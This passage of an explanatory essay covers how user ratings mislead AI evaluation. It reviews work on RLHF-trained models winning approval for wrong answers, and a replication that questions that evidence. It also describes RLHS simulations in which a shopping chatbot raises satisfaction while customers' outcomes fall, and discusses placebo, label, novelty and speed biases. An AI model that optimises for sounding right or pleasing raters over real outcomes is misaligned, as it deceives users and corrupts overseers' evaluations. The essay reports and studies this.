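However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers that sounded right.

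Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance for two options, to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. The software had also cut short about a third of the problems in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that task.

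Wen and colleagues replied that it is realistic for human judges to have limited information, since raters seldom read a long source in full. That is true of many raters, but Wen and colleagues hadn't mentioned the missing text in their paper, and a developer would normally try to fix such a gap. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, in which raters did approve more wrong answers. But this happened after training that made correct answers hard to learn, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary finetuning has the same result.

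The simulations in *RLHS* show a similar gap between satisfaction and outcomes, even though the model had the facts. A shopping chatbot could see each product's features, but the simulated customer could not. The researchers scored the outcome as −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the average outcome fell below zero. When the simulated customers gave ratings only after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and outcomes improved together.

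A rising approval rate is therefore least reliable as a sign of real improvement when raters can't check the answers. The test design from Wen and colleagues is still useful to developers, who can mix in questions with known answers and track how often raters accept wrong answers.

### Names, novelty and memory

Expectations about an AI can affect people even when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. Those who believed this expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people responded faster and performed better with a sham AI, even when the researchers had told them to expect it to work badly. A belief can therefore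 produce a real gain that the model did not cause.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of real chatbots reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Participants answered nearly the same questions before and after using a chatbot, such as whether it would increase their productivity and, afterward, whether it had. A company may therefore raise a model's ratings by announcing an update confidently, even if the update doesn't improve the model.

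Knowing the source can also lower a rating. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) found that people generally preferred AI answers to human ones, but much less so when they knew which was which. Names can also affect automated judges, though the evidence is mixed. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for one set of texts rose from 11% to 51% when the researchers labelled them as Claude's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that showing names to eight automated judges of medical answers barely changed their bias towards their own answers, which they presumably favoured for their style.

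People can prefer a product because it is labeled "new". Wobbrock's team at the University of Washington had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in appearance and in whether they were labeled old or new. Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one. For the chatbots, people rated whichever version they preferred up to 11.6% higher. The same error can occur in an A/B test if users can see that they have a new version, and the effect may fade after a few weeks.

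Hiding the names and labels removes these influences, but a blind vote can still depend on more than what the answer says. Compar:IA, the French voting site, sometimes reuses a stored answer and shows it all at once instead of word by word. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that this lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. The site chose at random when to reuse an answer, so quality can't explain the loss. Perhaps people assume an instant answer is careless. In a side-by-side test, both answers should appear at the same pace unless the developer also wants to test speed.

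The evidence about memory is less direct. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, which is consistent with what people reported at the time. But the trial from those months shows that such reports could be badly wrong, so respondents may accurately remember a mistaken estimate. Chen and colleagues propose a better test that exposes people to stronger or weaker AI, then has them rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up later. This would separate a change in standards from a change in the answers and show how long the new standard lasts.

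### Which questions can users answer?

Users know best which of two answers they prefer now, if the models' names are hidden and both answers arrive in the same way. Individual choices are noisy, but their average can be steady, as it was on Arena in 2024 while voters' standards rose.

Finding out whether the model helped requires an outcome check. Users can supply much of the evidence by recording when a task began and ended, whether the code ran, or whether the product had the feature they needed. They can't observe what would have happened without the model or with the older version, so the developer has to provide that comparison through random assignment. The developer also has to settle the list of tasks in advance and make sure people complete them under both conditions, or it will run into the problem that spoiled METR's second trial.

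When users are asked whether the assistant is better than last year, they have to rely on memory, and their standards may have changed. If last year's model still runs, the developer can instead show users its answer to a current request beside the new model's answer and ask which is better, which is easier to judge. To track satisfaction as well, the developer can have users rate a small random share of answers from the old model each month. Saved pairs of prompts and answers allow an even stricter comparison because they also keep the questions fixed, though they gradually become less like what people ask. If the developer deletes the old model and keeps none of its answers, it can rely only on users' memories.
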